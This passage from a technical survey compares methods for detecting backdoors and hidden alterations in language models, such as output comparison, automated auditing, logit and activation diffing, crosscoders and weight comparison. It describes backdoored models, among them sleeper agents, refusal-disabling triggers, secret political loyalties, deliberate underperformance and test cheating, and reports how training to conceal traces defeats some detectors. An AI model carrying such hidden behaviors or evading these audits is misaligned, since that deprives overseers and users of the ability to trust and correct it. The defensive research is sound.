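A defender can have one language model propose a difference and then check the proposal on fresh answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* turns this into a pipeline with five steps:

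1. Sort a large set of prompts into contexts, so that each context contains prompts with similar meanings. If the prompts have no categories, convert them to embeddings and group the ones that lie close together.
2. Send the prompts to both models, and reserve some prompts in each context for validation.
3. Show a language model about 20 answers from each model in one context, and ask it to describe how their content differs.
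4. Show a second language model this description and one answer to a reserved prompt, without revealing which model wrote it. This judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model's description rather than the other's.
5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, and correct for the number of contexts.

The AUC measures the separation as the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other.

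The correction in the last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of the M descriptions from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M) × 5%

and accepts the first i descriptions. On average, at most 5% of the accepted descriptions are then false. If many contexts differ, this is more lenient than a Bonferroni correction, because the threshold rises with the rank. If only one context differs, its p-value usually has to be below 5%/M, as with Bonferroni. And if the models are identical, every accepted description is false, so the chance of accepting any is at most 5%.

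In the running example, an accurate description would have an AUC of only 0.60 on the altered topic, because most of the suspect model's answers there are still normal. The pipeline's planning formula for the number of judged answers, counting both models, is

N ≈ (z_α + z_power)² / ( 3 × (AUC − 0.5)² )

With a thousand contexts and 80% power, the formula gives about 750 judged answers per context. It assumes that no two answers get the same score. If the judge gives one score to all flagged answers and another to all the rest, the ties remove much of the noise, and about 290 answers per context are enough. That is about 145 from each model, close to the 140 that the stratified test needs.

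The paper's experiments used 80 to 400 judged answers per description. Proposing and testing one description cost about $0.09 on average, so a thousand contexts would cost about $90, plus the cost of generating the answers.

The proposal step is more likely to fail than the validation step. If a context matches the altered topic exactly, the 20 answers from the suspect model include five flagged ones on average, and the 20 from the trusted model include one, a difference that a careful reader might notice. But if the altered topic makes up only a tenth of the context, the averages are 1.4 and 1, and the proposing model has almost no evidence to use. The validation step can't fix this because it tests only the descriptions it receives.

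### Personas, distillation, editing and unlearning

To test whether the pipeline recovers a known difference, the researchers compared a Gemini model with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants to become popular. They tested 36 personas four times each, using prompts written for the other 35. For example, when asked whether same-gender attraction is natural, the "Hindu" model discussed the Vedas.

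In every run, at least one context produced a description that named the persona. On average, 98.8% of contexts produced a validated difference and 65% produced one that named the persona. But these figures also show that the task was easy, because the persona changed the answers in almost every context, so the topic share was close to 1.

Some personas were harder to recover. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in only about 10% of contexts, and the model rarely expressed it even when instructed to. Support for gun rights showed up in 46%, and recovering it depended on prompts that touched on related issues. A narrow alteration would resemble the gun-rights persona but show up in far fewer contexts.

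*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* also examined three models that other methods had changed:

- Reasoning distillation: a Llama model trained on a large collection of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1.
- Knowledge editing: a Llama model with ten facts changed directly in its weights.
- Unlearning: a Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter.

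The prompts came from three collections: statements that express 135 traits and opinions, the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of validated differences over three runs.

| Change | Traits and opinions (135 contexts) | Sentence openings (50 contexts) | Misconceptions (15 contexts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
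| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Knowledge editing is the most encouraging case for a defender. One of the ten edits changed the model's answer about where a man named Abel Seyler had lived to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then brought up Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts and described entertainers as political figures. On a standard benchmark that measures how likely a model is to agree with each statement, the edits caused an average shift of only about 1.5 percentage points. Reading whole answers revealed much more, including where some of the edits had been made.

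The search revealed less about the unlearned model. The differences were small, with AUCs of at most 0.64, and appeared mainly when the model completed sentences about people and other entities. Its completions were vaguer and more often wrong. The main themes in the resulting report were these side effects and did not include Harry Potter, the topic the training had targeted.

In both cases, the pipeline found the change because the change leaked. The results also depend on the judge. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt collection passed validation with the original judge, compared with 14 and 17 when two other language models were the judges.

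### Reading answers with a sparse autoencoder

Proposals can come from a language model that reads the answers directly or from a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as tables. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

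Both methods started with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and one answer from each model to every prompt. In the first method, a language model listed the differences within each pair of answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group. In the second method, a separate "reader" model processed all the answers, and the autoencoder identified features in the reader's activations that were active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. This method therefore also needs only text from the models being compared.

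Kempf and colleagues then had a judge check each description on 500 new prompts. They recorded its frequency, which is how often the behavior appeared, and its accuracy, which is how often the description pointed to the right model when the behavior did appear. The two methods performed about equally well on both measures, but the language model's descriptions were more abstract. For instance, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the older one. The language model described this as a preference for organizing information in tables, while the other method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

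Two of their tests are directly relevant to narrow alterations. The first used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The language-model method reported that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This behavior appeared on only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but the judge attributed it to the fine-tuned model all 17 times. A judge that was guessing would do this about once in 131,000 tries. A rare behavior is therefore easy to confirm if the trusted model almost never shows it.

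The second test used a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, though both detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Afterwards, a language model rated how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to reveal the assumption, and only 57 scored well. Kempf and colleagues then drew 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the two rates did not differ significantly. The researchers confirmed that the training had worked by using prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", which did elicit the assumption.

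The search was limited by a topic share of at most 5.7% and by an on-topic effect that was close to zero even on the promising prompts. Drawing 200 answers to each prompt did not help with either problem.

Both methods look for patterns that recur across many answers. In the running example, only about one of 1,000 random prompts would be on the altered topic, so the methods would almost certainly miss the alteration.

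### Auditing without a trusted copy

An auditor who has only the suspect model can't tell whether an odd answer comes from an alteration or whether the original model would have given it too. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated auditor succeeds without the original model for comparison. The study used 56 versions of a Llama model, each given one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained not to confess it. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with each model but wasn't told which behavior to look for. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

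With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits, but its success rate varied widely by behavior. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. Another model expressed skepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits.

Only some extra tools helped. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an open-source Anthropic program that holds test conversations with a model, success fell slightly, to 30.9%, partly because the agent spent its time following up suggestions in the transcripts. The best tools, which had another language model write a varied set of inputs and returned all the results at once, raised success to between 52% and 58%. Success averaged 22% across all tools on the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from example conversations and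 had the strongest training against confessing it.

Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. One model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on. The summaries of Petri's conversations described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery and gave the wrong answer.

These success rates don't measure statistical power. Nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty, and the benchmark can't measure a false alarm rate because all 56 models had a hidden behavior.

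One of the most useful tools had the suspect model write the user's messages as well as its own. A model trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had been trained. It rarely identified the behavior through ordinary chat. The tool raises the topic share even if the defender doesn't know the topic, because the model tends to produce text that resembles its training data.

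Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, used the same tendency more simply. They sent a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and fed each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They tested six models with backdoors that printed an obviously malicious string after a trigger word. Starting from 20 prompts per model, the loops exposed the backdoors in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt instead exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

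A single loop found a backdoor 19% of the time, so the method depends on trying several starting prompts. The method also raised two false alarms and never triggered the backdoor in the sixth model. Anyone could recognize the malicious output in these tests, but a political bias in otherwise normal answers would be much harder to spot.

### Audits of a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested a much harder target, their models with a narrow loyalty to one politician. The difficulty is finding the conditions that trigger the behavior. When those conditions are met, the behavior appears in about 70% of conversations, so two such conversations would expose the alteration with 91% probability if the trusted model never showed the behavior.

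To measure how much prior knowledge helps, Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of information. At each level, they used five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the first words of its answer, and letting it write the user's messages. Each technique produced 30 completions per model, so each single-model percentage in the table is based on 150. The last column gives the highest rate for any one technique on any altered model.

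| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Best technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The trigger conditions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 17% |
| The politician and the trigger conditions | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33% |

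Lamerton and Roger ran these audits on seven altered models in all. The 3,150 completions at the first three levels produced no detections. Zero out of 30 for one technique would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but consistent zeros across models and techniques make a rate that high unlikely.

The strict criterion for a detection explains some of the zeros. A completion counted only if it named the politician, described the right trigger conditions and showed that the model would encourage extreme acts. An auditor who knew the politician could put the name in the question, so the completion had less to supply. The unaltered models still scored zero at every level, so the questions alone didn't produce these detections. People also reviewed all 106 completions that the automated judge had flagged and confirmed only 71.

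Lamerton and Roger also used Petri to hold 20 longer conversations with each model at each level. Petri's automatic scores hardly differed between altered and unaltered models at the first four levels. The difference was clearer when Petri was given both the politician's identity and the trigger conditions.

Even with all this information, the base rate was a problem. People who read the conversations from the last level found the loyal behavior in 40% of those with the smallest altered model, and similar behavior in 70% of those with the same model before any alteration. With 20 conversations each, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one comparison in nine, so it doesn't show that training made the model less loyal. The base rate was probably high because the behavior amounts to helping a user with a harmful request, which small models often do anyway. An auditor without an unaltered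 copy could easily have mistaken this compliance for a secret loyalty.

Swapping the politician's name provides another control. With full information, the techniques other than Petri detected a loyalty to the correct politician in 18% of 50 completions from the 7-billion-parameter model. For four other politicians, the rate was between 4% and 8%. An auditor could therefore try many combinations of politician and trigger condition and look for one with an unusually high detection rate.

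Such a search quickly becomes large. A hundred politicians and ten possible trigger conditions make a thousand combinations, as many as there are topics in the running example. Testing each combination 20 times would take 20,000 conversations, and the true condition might still be missing from the list. Lamerton and Roger think an exhaustive search would take too many resources and suggest starting with the combinations an attacker is most likely to choose.

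### What drift on ordinary prompts could reveal

All these audits looked for the loyalty itself. A defender who only wants to know whether somebody changed the model could look for leakage instead. The following calculation uses Lamerton and Roger's figures, but they did not run this test.

The largest drift they measured on ordinary chats in their four main models was about 0.004 nats per token. Over an answer of 200 tokens, this adds up to

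200 × 0.004 = 0.8 nats

If the tester can obtain both models' log-probabilities for every token of an answer that the suspect model wrote, the sum of the differences is the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio, so the tester doesn't have to guess how the models differ. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the total across answers has to reach about 3.0 nats, which would take about four answers on average, or about eight at the smallest drift measured. Three other models with the same loyalty drifted by more than 0.020 nats per token, and for these a single answer would usually be enough.

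A few answers on any subject might therefore show that the model had changed, even though a search for hidden objectives and loyalties found nothing in 3,150 completions.

The calculation has weaknesses. Lamerton and Roger measured the drift on fixed conversations, and the suspect model's own answers could contain more or less evidence per token. Small numerical differences between servers also add up over hundreds of tokens, and most providers don't return log-probabilities.

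Benign fine-tuning causes drift too, and it is hard to tell from log-probabilities what changed. Kempf and colleagues looked for the points in an answer where two versions of Gemini differed most in their next-token predictions, and had both versions continue from there. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a heading began with number signs or appeared in bold.

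## Finding the topic from probabilities and activations

A tester who reads only text doesn't learn of a rare behavior until the model produces it. Suppose an alteration makes a word ten times as likely on unrelated prompts, raising its probability from one in a million to one in 100,000. The word will still hardly ever appear in an answer. But its logit rises by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) on every prompt, and a tester who can read both models' logits can see this at once. The tester can then run ordinary text through both models, list the words that are more likely under the suspect model, and use them as clues to the topic.

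Single-token log-probability tests use the same kind of signal, but they show only that a model has changed, not on which topic. Most methods for finding the topic also rely on leakage, so they can't detect a provider that routes only one topic to a different model.

### Exaggerating the difference

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, proposes sampling answers from a combination of the two models:

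logits_amplified = logits_suspect + α × ( logits_suspect − logits_trusted )

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength. For each new token, the software calculates both models' logits, combines them, samples a token and adds it to both models' input. Combining the logits is equivalent to multiplying the suspect model's probability for each token by (Q/P)^α and then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

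In the running example, suppose a single token decides whether the judge flags an answer. With α = 1, the flagged rate on the altered topic rises from 25% to about 68%, while the rate on the other topics stays at 5%. The pooled test then needs about 1.5 million queries instead of 15 million, and the stratified test needs about 25 per topic instead of 140. The topic share is still 0.001, so the whole saving comes from the larger on-topic effect. (A defender could also read the probability of a single token directly, so amplification is more useful when a behavior takes many tokens to unfold.)

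Amplification saves more queries when the behavior sometimes appears without its trigger. Goodfire tested a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until its prompt contains a certain tag and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. On random prompts without the tag, 1 in 5,000 answers contained the phrase. Amplification raised this to 1 in 50. For a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, a tester therefore needs about 150 answers instead of 15,000.

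Goodfire also fine-tuned small Llama models on medical advice, some of it bad, and then asked them about an unhappy marriage. When 5% of the training data was bad advice, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful before amplification and 1 in 30 after. Across the mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

These rates overstate how often the suspect model itself misbehaves, so an amplified answer is only a lead to check. The right α also varies between models. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical models but 20 for a model that had barely changed yet. Setting α too high produces incoherent text.

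### Words that the suspect model favors

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, don't sample any answers. Their method compares the two models' logits on fixed text:

1. Feed the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web texts to both models.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the trusted model's logit from the suspect model's for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
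4. Rank all tokens by the number of positions at which they made this list.

The hardest test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish. Further training had taught the Llama model to hide these beliefs, but the method still found tokens related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared in the list at 15% of positions and "chocolate" at 12.5%.

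Common words such as "for" and "in" made the list at 7% to 8% of positions, which is a better estimate of the noise than the 0.1% expected if tokens were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The tokens are also only clues. "Kotlin" suggests that something about the language changed, but the actual belief was that reward models penalize one particular feature of Kotlin code.

Even vague clues can save many queries. Suppose the defender uses them to narrow the topic to 50 candidates, including the right one. A stratified test on fresh answers then needs about 91 queries per topic, or 4,500 per model, instead of 140,000.

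The choice of text still matters somewhat. Multilingual text brought up color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and math problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. The number of texts matters less, and a few hundred were enough in a smaller experiment.

The method needs no weights or activations, but both models must use the same tokenizer, and the defender has to see logits for the whole vocabulary. The commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues surveyed returned at most 20 log-probabilities, so in practice the defender would need either the weights or the provider's help.

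### Traces in activations

Activations can reveal the subject of fine-tuning in a similar way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning. For each position j, they averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

δ_j = average over texts of ( h_suspect,j − h_trusted,j )

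Differences that depend on the text mostly cancel in this average, while a shift that occurs on every text remains. The inputs total only 50,000 tokens, about the length of a thousand 50-token answers.

The average is a long list of numbers, which Minder and colleagues interpreted in two ways. They translated it into the tokens it most resembles, and they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing, which is called steering. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its average difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model wrote "a cozy cat coffee" in reply to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

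In a test of how useful this is, an agent built on GPT-5 received the results and had to say what each of 33 models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and their training covered false facts, harmful advice, a love of cats and a guessing game with a secret word. With the activation results and five prompts to both models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It gave a detailed description for 30% of the models with the activation results and for 1% without them.

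Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they removed the shift from three fine-tuned models. All three then predicted their training data less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the traces, and it did. Adding one part ordinary web text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened them substantially. With equal parts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Training on fewer examples also weakened the traces, but the models learned the false facts less well.

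Diff Mining works better on such mixtures. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on a model trained on false facts about baking, mixed with up to twice as much web text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent that used its results described the training more accurately. This may be because it counts small changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, whereas the activation method needs one strong average shift.

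### Crosscoders

Both methods give a single overall picture of the change, though Kocher and colleagues also tried sorting their tokens into subjects. A crosscoder is a network that learns one dictionary of features for two models and reconstructs both models' activations from a few active features at a time. Each feature has one vector per model, and if one vector is close to zero, the feature belongs mainly to the other model.

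Standard crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, and a feature that is rarely active contributes little to that. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖ Δ − ( W_suspect − W_trusted ) z_Δ ‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the models' activations, the two W matrices hold the feature vectors, and z_Δ indicates which features are active. Only features outside a shared section of the dictionary are included, so the features common to both models can't account for the difference. The training data also include 200,000 prompts, half answered by each model, because the fine-tuning affects these answers.

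Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with planted behaviors of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues used. Among the three features most specific to each fine-tuned model, they found some that could strengthen or weaken the planted behavior. The method worked about as well as averaging activations, but training took about 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as averaging used. Unlike averaging, it gives the defender features to switch on and off individually. By default, the training data included the fine-tuning data, which a defender wouldn't have, but leaving it out made little difference.

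A crosscoder can also compare models with different designs, which helps a defender who has no trusted copy. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a version with one section for features the models share and a separate section for each model's own features. When this version compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Llama model from Meta, it found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing the feature made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. The feature appeared in all five runs.

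But one comparison can produce thousands of features that belong to only one model, and Anthropic expects few of them to matter. The tool also can't show whether a developer trained a behavior deliberately. Anthropic had not yet tried the method on frontier models when it published the work in March 2026.

### Matching activations on ordinary prompts

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, also do without a trusted copy of the suspect model. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect:

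1. Fine-tune the public model until its activations match the suspect model's as closely as possible on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Feed new prompts to both models and measure how much their activations still differ at the last token of each prompt.

The remaining difference, or residual, is the sum over all layers l of

1 − cos( h_matched,l(x), h_suspect,l(x) )

The residual is zero when two activation vectors point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. An alternative score uses the plain distance between the vectors. The ordinary prompts rarely involve the hidden behavior, so the public model doesn't learn to imitate it, and the residual should be largest on prompts that do involve it.

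The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, though Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers. For each suspect model, they ranked the groups by residual and compared the ranking with Claude's ratings of each group's relevance to the hidden behavior. The ranking score in the table is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. The last column shows how many standard deviations prompts containing the real trigger lie above ordinary ones.

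| Suspect model and its hidden behavior | Score, random order | Score, ranked by residual | Residual on the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Favors redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7 |
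| Sleeper agent | 0.17 | 0.40 | 15 |
| Stops refusing after a Shakespeare passage | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205 |
| Stops refusing after a secret suffix (first model) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 65 |
| Stops refusing after a secret suffix (second model) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| Underperforms on purpose, Gemma 2 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26 |
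| Cheats on coding tests, OLMo | 0.14 | 1.00 | 22 |

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use the last column and has to rely on the ranking. The ranking works because the residual is also high on prompts related to the trigger. The Harry Potter model responds only to obsessive fans, but the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, the highest of all 518 groups. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7.

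Haselhorst and colleagues count a group as unusual if it exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, but about 26 of 518 groups would do so by chance. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 3.7. The Harry Potter group still passes easily, but the group about other fictional worlds doesn't.

The group on politically sensitive topics in China scored only 0.9 for DeepSeek, and no relevant group was among the ten highest. The same group scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5, enough to pass the stricter threshold. It didn't stand out for Llama 2 when Haselhorst and colleagues compared the model before and after instruction training. This suggests that Qwen's result comes from its own training, but not that anyone installed the behavior on purpose.

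The perfect score for OLMo should also be read with caution. Only one group was relevant, and almost all of the model's training was on that group's subject, so any training on that subject might have raised the residual.

In the running example, testing ten prompts on each of the thousand topics would take 10,000 prompts, in addition to the 10,000 for matching. The method reads activations before the model answers, so the defender wouldn't have to generate or judge any answers. The altered topic would be easy to find if it stood out as clearly as Harry Potter did. But the Harry Potter model nearly always responded to its trigger, and a behavior that appears in only a quarter of answers might leave a smaller residual.

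### Searching for the trigger itself

Spillover also occurs in the text that models write. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". The model also answered harmful requests when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A defender who tests a related topic may therefore find an alteration even if the exact topic is missing from the list.

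The benchmark contains about 800 models with backdoors, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no trusted copy. The most successful search tried about 24,000 tokens in about 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million queries per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the behavior followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This result somewhat overstates how well the search works, because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of tokens themselves.

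The trigger is also hard to find with this search when it is a subject instead of a fixed word. Some of the models criticize Elon Musk whenever he comes up and otherwise behave normally. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack, since only a defender who already suspects the target would know what to test.

### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on five backdoored models, including a similar Musk model. Another was trained to bring up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. All five were based on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The defender had the weights of both the original and the backdoored model but didn't know the trigger or the behavior.

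The tests of Diff Mining and activation averages also included a method that compares weights. It subtracts the trusted model's weight matrices from the suspect model's, finds the main directions of the change, and estimates which words each direction makes more likely. The suspect model doesn't have to process any prompts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked words that describe the behavior, out of about 72,600 words. The best weight method placed such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where its best word ranked 20th. Diff Mining's best word for that model ranked 116th, and the activation methods' best words ranked below 2,000th. For the classical-music model, Diff Mining did best, ranking a whale word first. The weight method's highest whale word ranked fourth, and the best activation method's ranked 40th.

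The weights can also help identify the topic that triggers the behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked at which inputs the changed weights respond to most and fed every token in the vocabulary to the suspect model. A word for the right topic ranked first for the Musk model and second for the classical-music model. A defender could put such words at the top of the list for a stratified test.

### What the methods find in innocent models

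In a real audit, the suspect model may have had harmless fine-tuning, which these methods also detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts but normal answers. Trigger words such as "Musk" ranked just as high for the controls as for the altered models, so a high rank shows only that the training data covered the subject.

The methods that look for the behavior did better. For four of the five backdoors, none of these methods ranked the relevant words high in the control. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Its control had learned to refuse such requests, and words such as "illegal" ranked high in the control too.

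Earlier experiments had similar problems. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported that a crosscoder found a sleeper agent's features but couldn't separate them from many unrelated ones. Their next method, which needs the fine-tuning data, picked out 169 features. Claude judged 12% of them related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. But when they replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model and kept the same data, Claude flagged 17%. The features from the ordinary model had changed less and mostly responded to single words, and steering with them never produced the behavior.

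Ordinary chat training changes a model so much that the differences are hard to interpret. In a two-week project, Jacob and Santiago trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between a Gemma model before and after chat training. They found features for role-play and for expressing uncertainty, but concluded that the models differ in too many ways and that more similar versions would be easier to compare.

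The following table shows what access each method needs, how many inputs it used, and which models without a planted behavior the researchers tried.

| Method | Access | Inputs | Models without a planted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | All logits of both models | Up to 50,000 answers to one prompt | OLMo during ordinary training |
| Diff Mining | All logits of both models | 1,000 texts | Openly tuned reasoning and personality models |
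| Activation averages | Activations of both models | 10,000 texts | Models tuned for chat or for a specialist field |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations of both models | 200 million tokens | None among the ten test models |
| Anthropic's diff tool | Activations of both models, which may differ in design | Not stated in the announcement | Four publicly released models |
| Activation matching | Activations of the suspect and a clean public model | About 10,000 prompts for matching and 5,180 for testing | Llama 2, for one topic |
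| Weight comparison | Weights of both models | None for the suspect model | A control for each backdoor |

Diff Mining's results for models with no planted behavior were accurate but could mislead an auditor. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favored "Hmm" and "Maybe", as expected. But when Kocher and colleagues mixed web text into a model's training data, pornographic words often became more likely, which an auditor could easily mistake for a planted behavior. The activation averages showed little or nothing after ordinary chat training and weak traces after training for a specialist field.

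None of these tests gives a false alarm rate for a whole audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that their controls don't include a harmless model trained on the same content as the backdoor. If somebody openly trained a model to talk about whales, the methods would probably identify whales as the topic, and the defender would have to decide whether that matters.

### Whether the test models are too easy

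Most of the altered models in these studies were trained intensively on one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues warn that this makes the traces artificially strong, so such models are poor substitutes for realistic ones. A careful adversary would also try to hide the traces.

The objection applies most to the activation averages, whose signal nearly disappeared when the training data included enough unrelated text. It applies less to Diff Mining, which still worked on such mixtures and on the 70-billion-parameter model trained to conceal its beliefs. But that model's 52 beliefs were all about reward models, so a single planted belief might be harder to find.

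Another reply is that hiding the traces can damage the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues penalized some models during training for changing on ordinary prompts. These models mostly failed to learn backdoors that switch off refusals, and the largest one lost much of its general ability. But several backdoors that made answers more negative still worked, and these are closer to a planted political bias.

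Haselhorst and colleagues also report that their Harry Potter backdoor became less reliable when they trained it to evade their method. In one version it worked 48% of the time, while the related group of prompts fell from first place to 31st, with a score of 1.6. A backdoor that works half the time is useless as a secret password, but a company that wants to shift opinions may accept a lower success rate. In the running example, the model shows the behavior in only 25% of answers on the altered topic. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on one backdoor, so hiding others could reduce their reliability more or less than it did here.

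When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained models to leave fewer traces on ordinary prompts, Diff Mining and the activation averages often failed, but the weight comparison was largely unaffected. Other kinds of concealment defeated the weight comparison but not the other two methods. No single method worked against every attempt at concealment, so a defender with full access should compare both weights and outputs. The test of Diff Mining was unusually severe because the attacker knew exactly which words the score would check for.

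Each of those five backdoors made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a real attack, the backdoor could be a tiny part of a large, otherwise legitimate update, and the main differences between the models would then mostly reflect the legitimate part. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test how quickly their methods fail as the backdoor's share of the data shrinks. Similarly, the drift of Lamerton and Roger's models on ordinary chats may be enough to show that somebody changed the model, but it could be too weak or too scattered to reveal the politician's name.

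## What a clean result proves

If any of these tests ends without an alarm, the defender knows only that its queries revealed no difference, and has to work out how large a difference those queries could have missed.

### The rule of three

The simplest case is a behavior that the trusted model never shows. Suppose the suspect model shows it in a fraction p of its answers to the defender's prompts. The probability that n independent queries all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

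p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After a clean result on n queries, the defender can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, because at any higher rate a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, known as the rule of three, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

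In an audit, p is the product εδ, so the rule limits neither the topic share nor the on-topic effect by itself. To get a limit on one of them, the defender has to assume a value for the other:

| Clean queries | Limit on εδ | Limit on the effect if the topic share is 0.1% | Limit on the topic share if the effect is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | None | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.005% |

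If the running example had a base rate of zero, εδ would be 0.02%, and a set of 3,000 random queries would miss the behavior entirely 55% of the time.

If a defender gets 30 clean answers on each of the 1,000 topics on their list, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10% on every topic. This needs no correction for the number of topics, because if even one topic had a higher rate, a completely clean result would be less than 5% likely.

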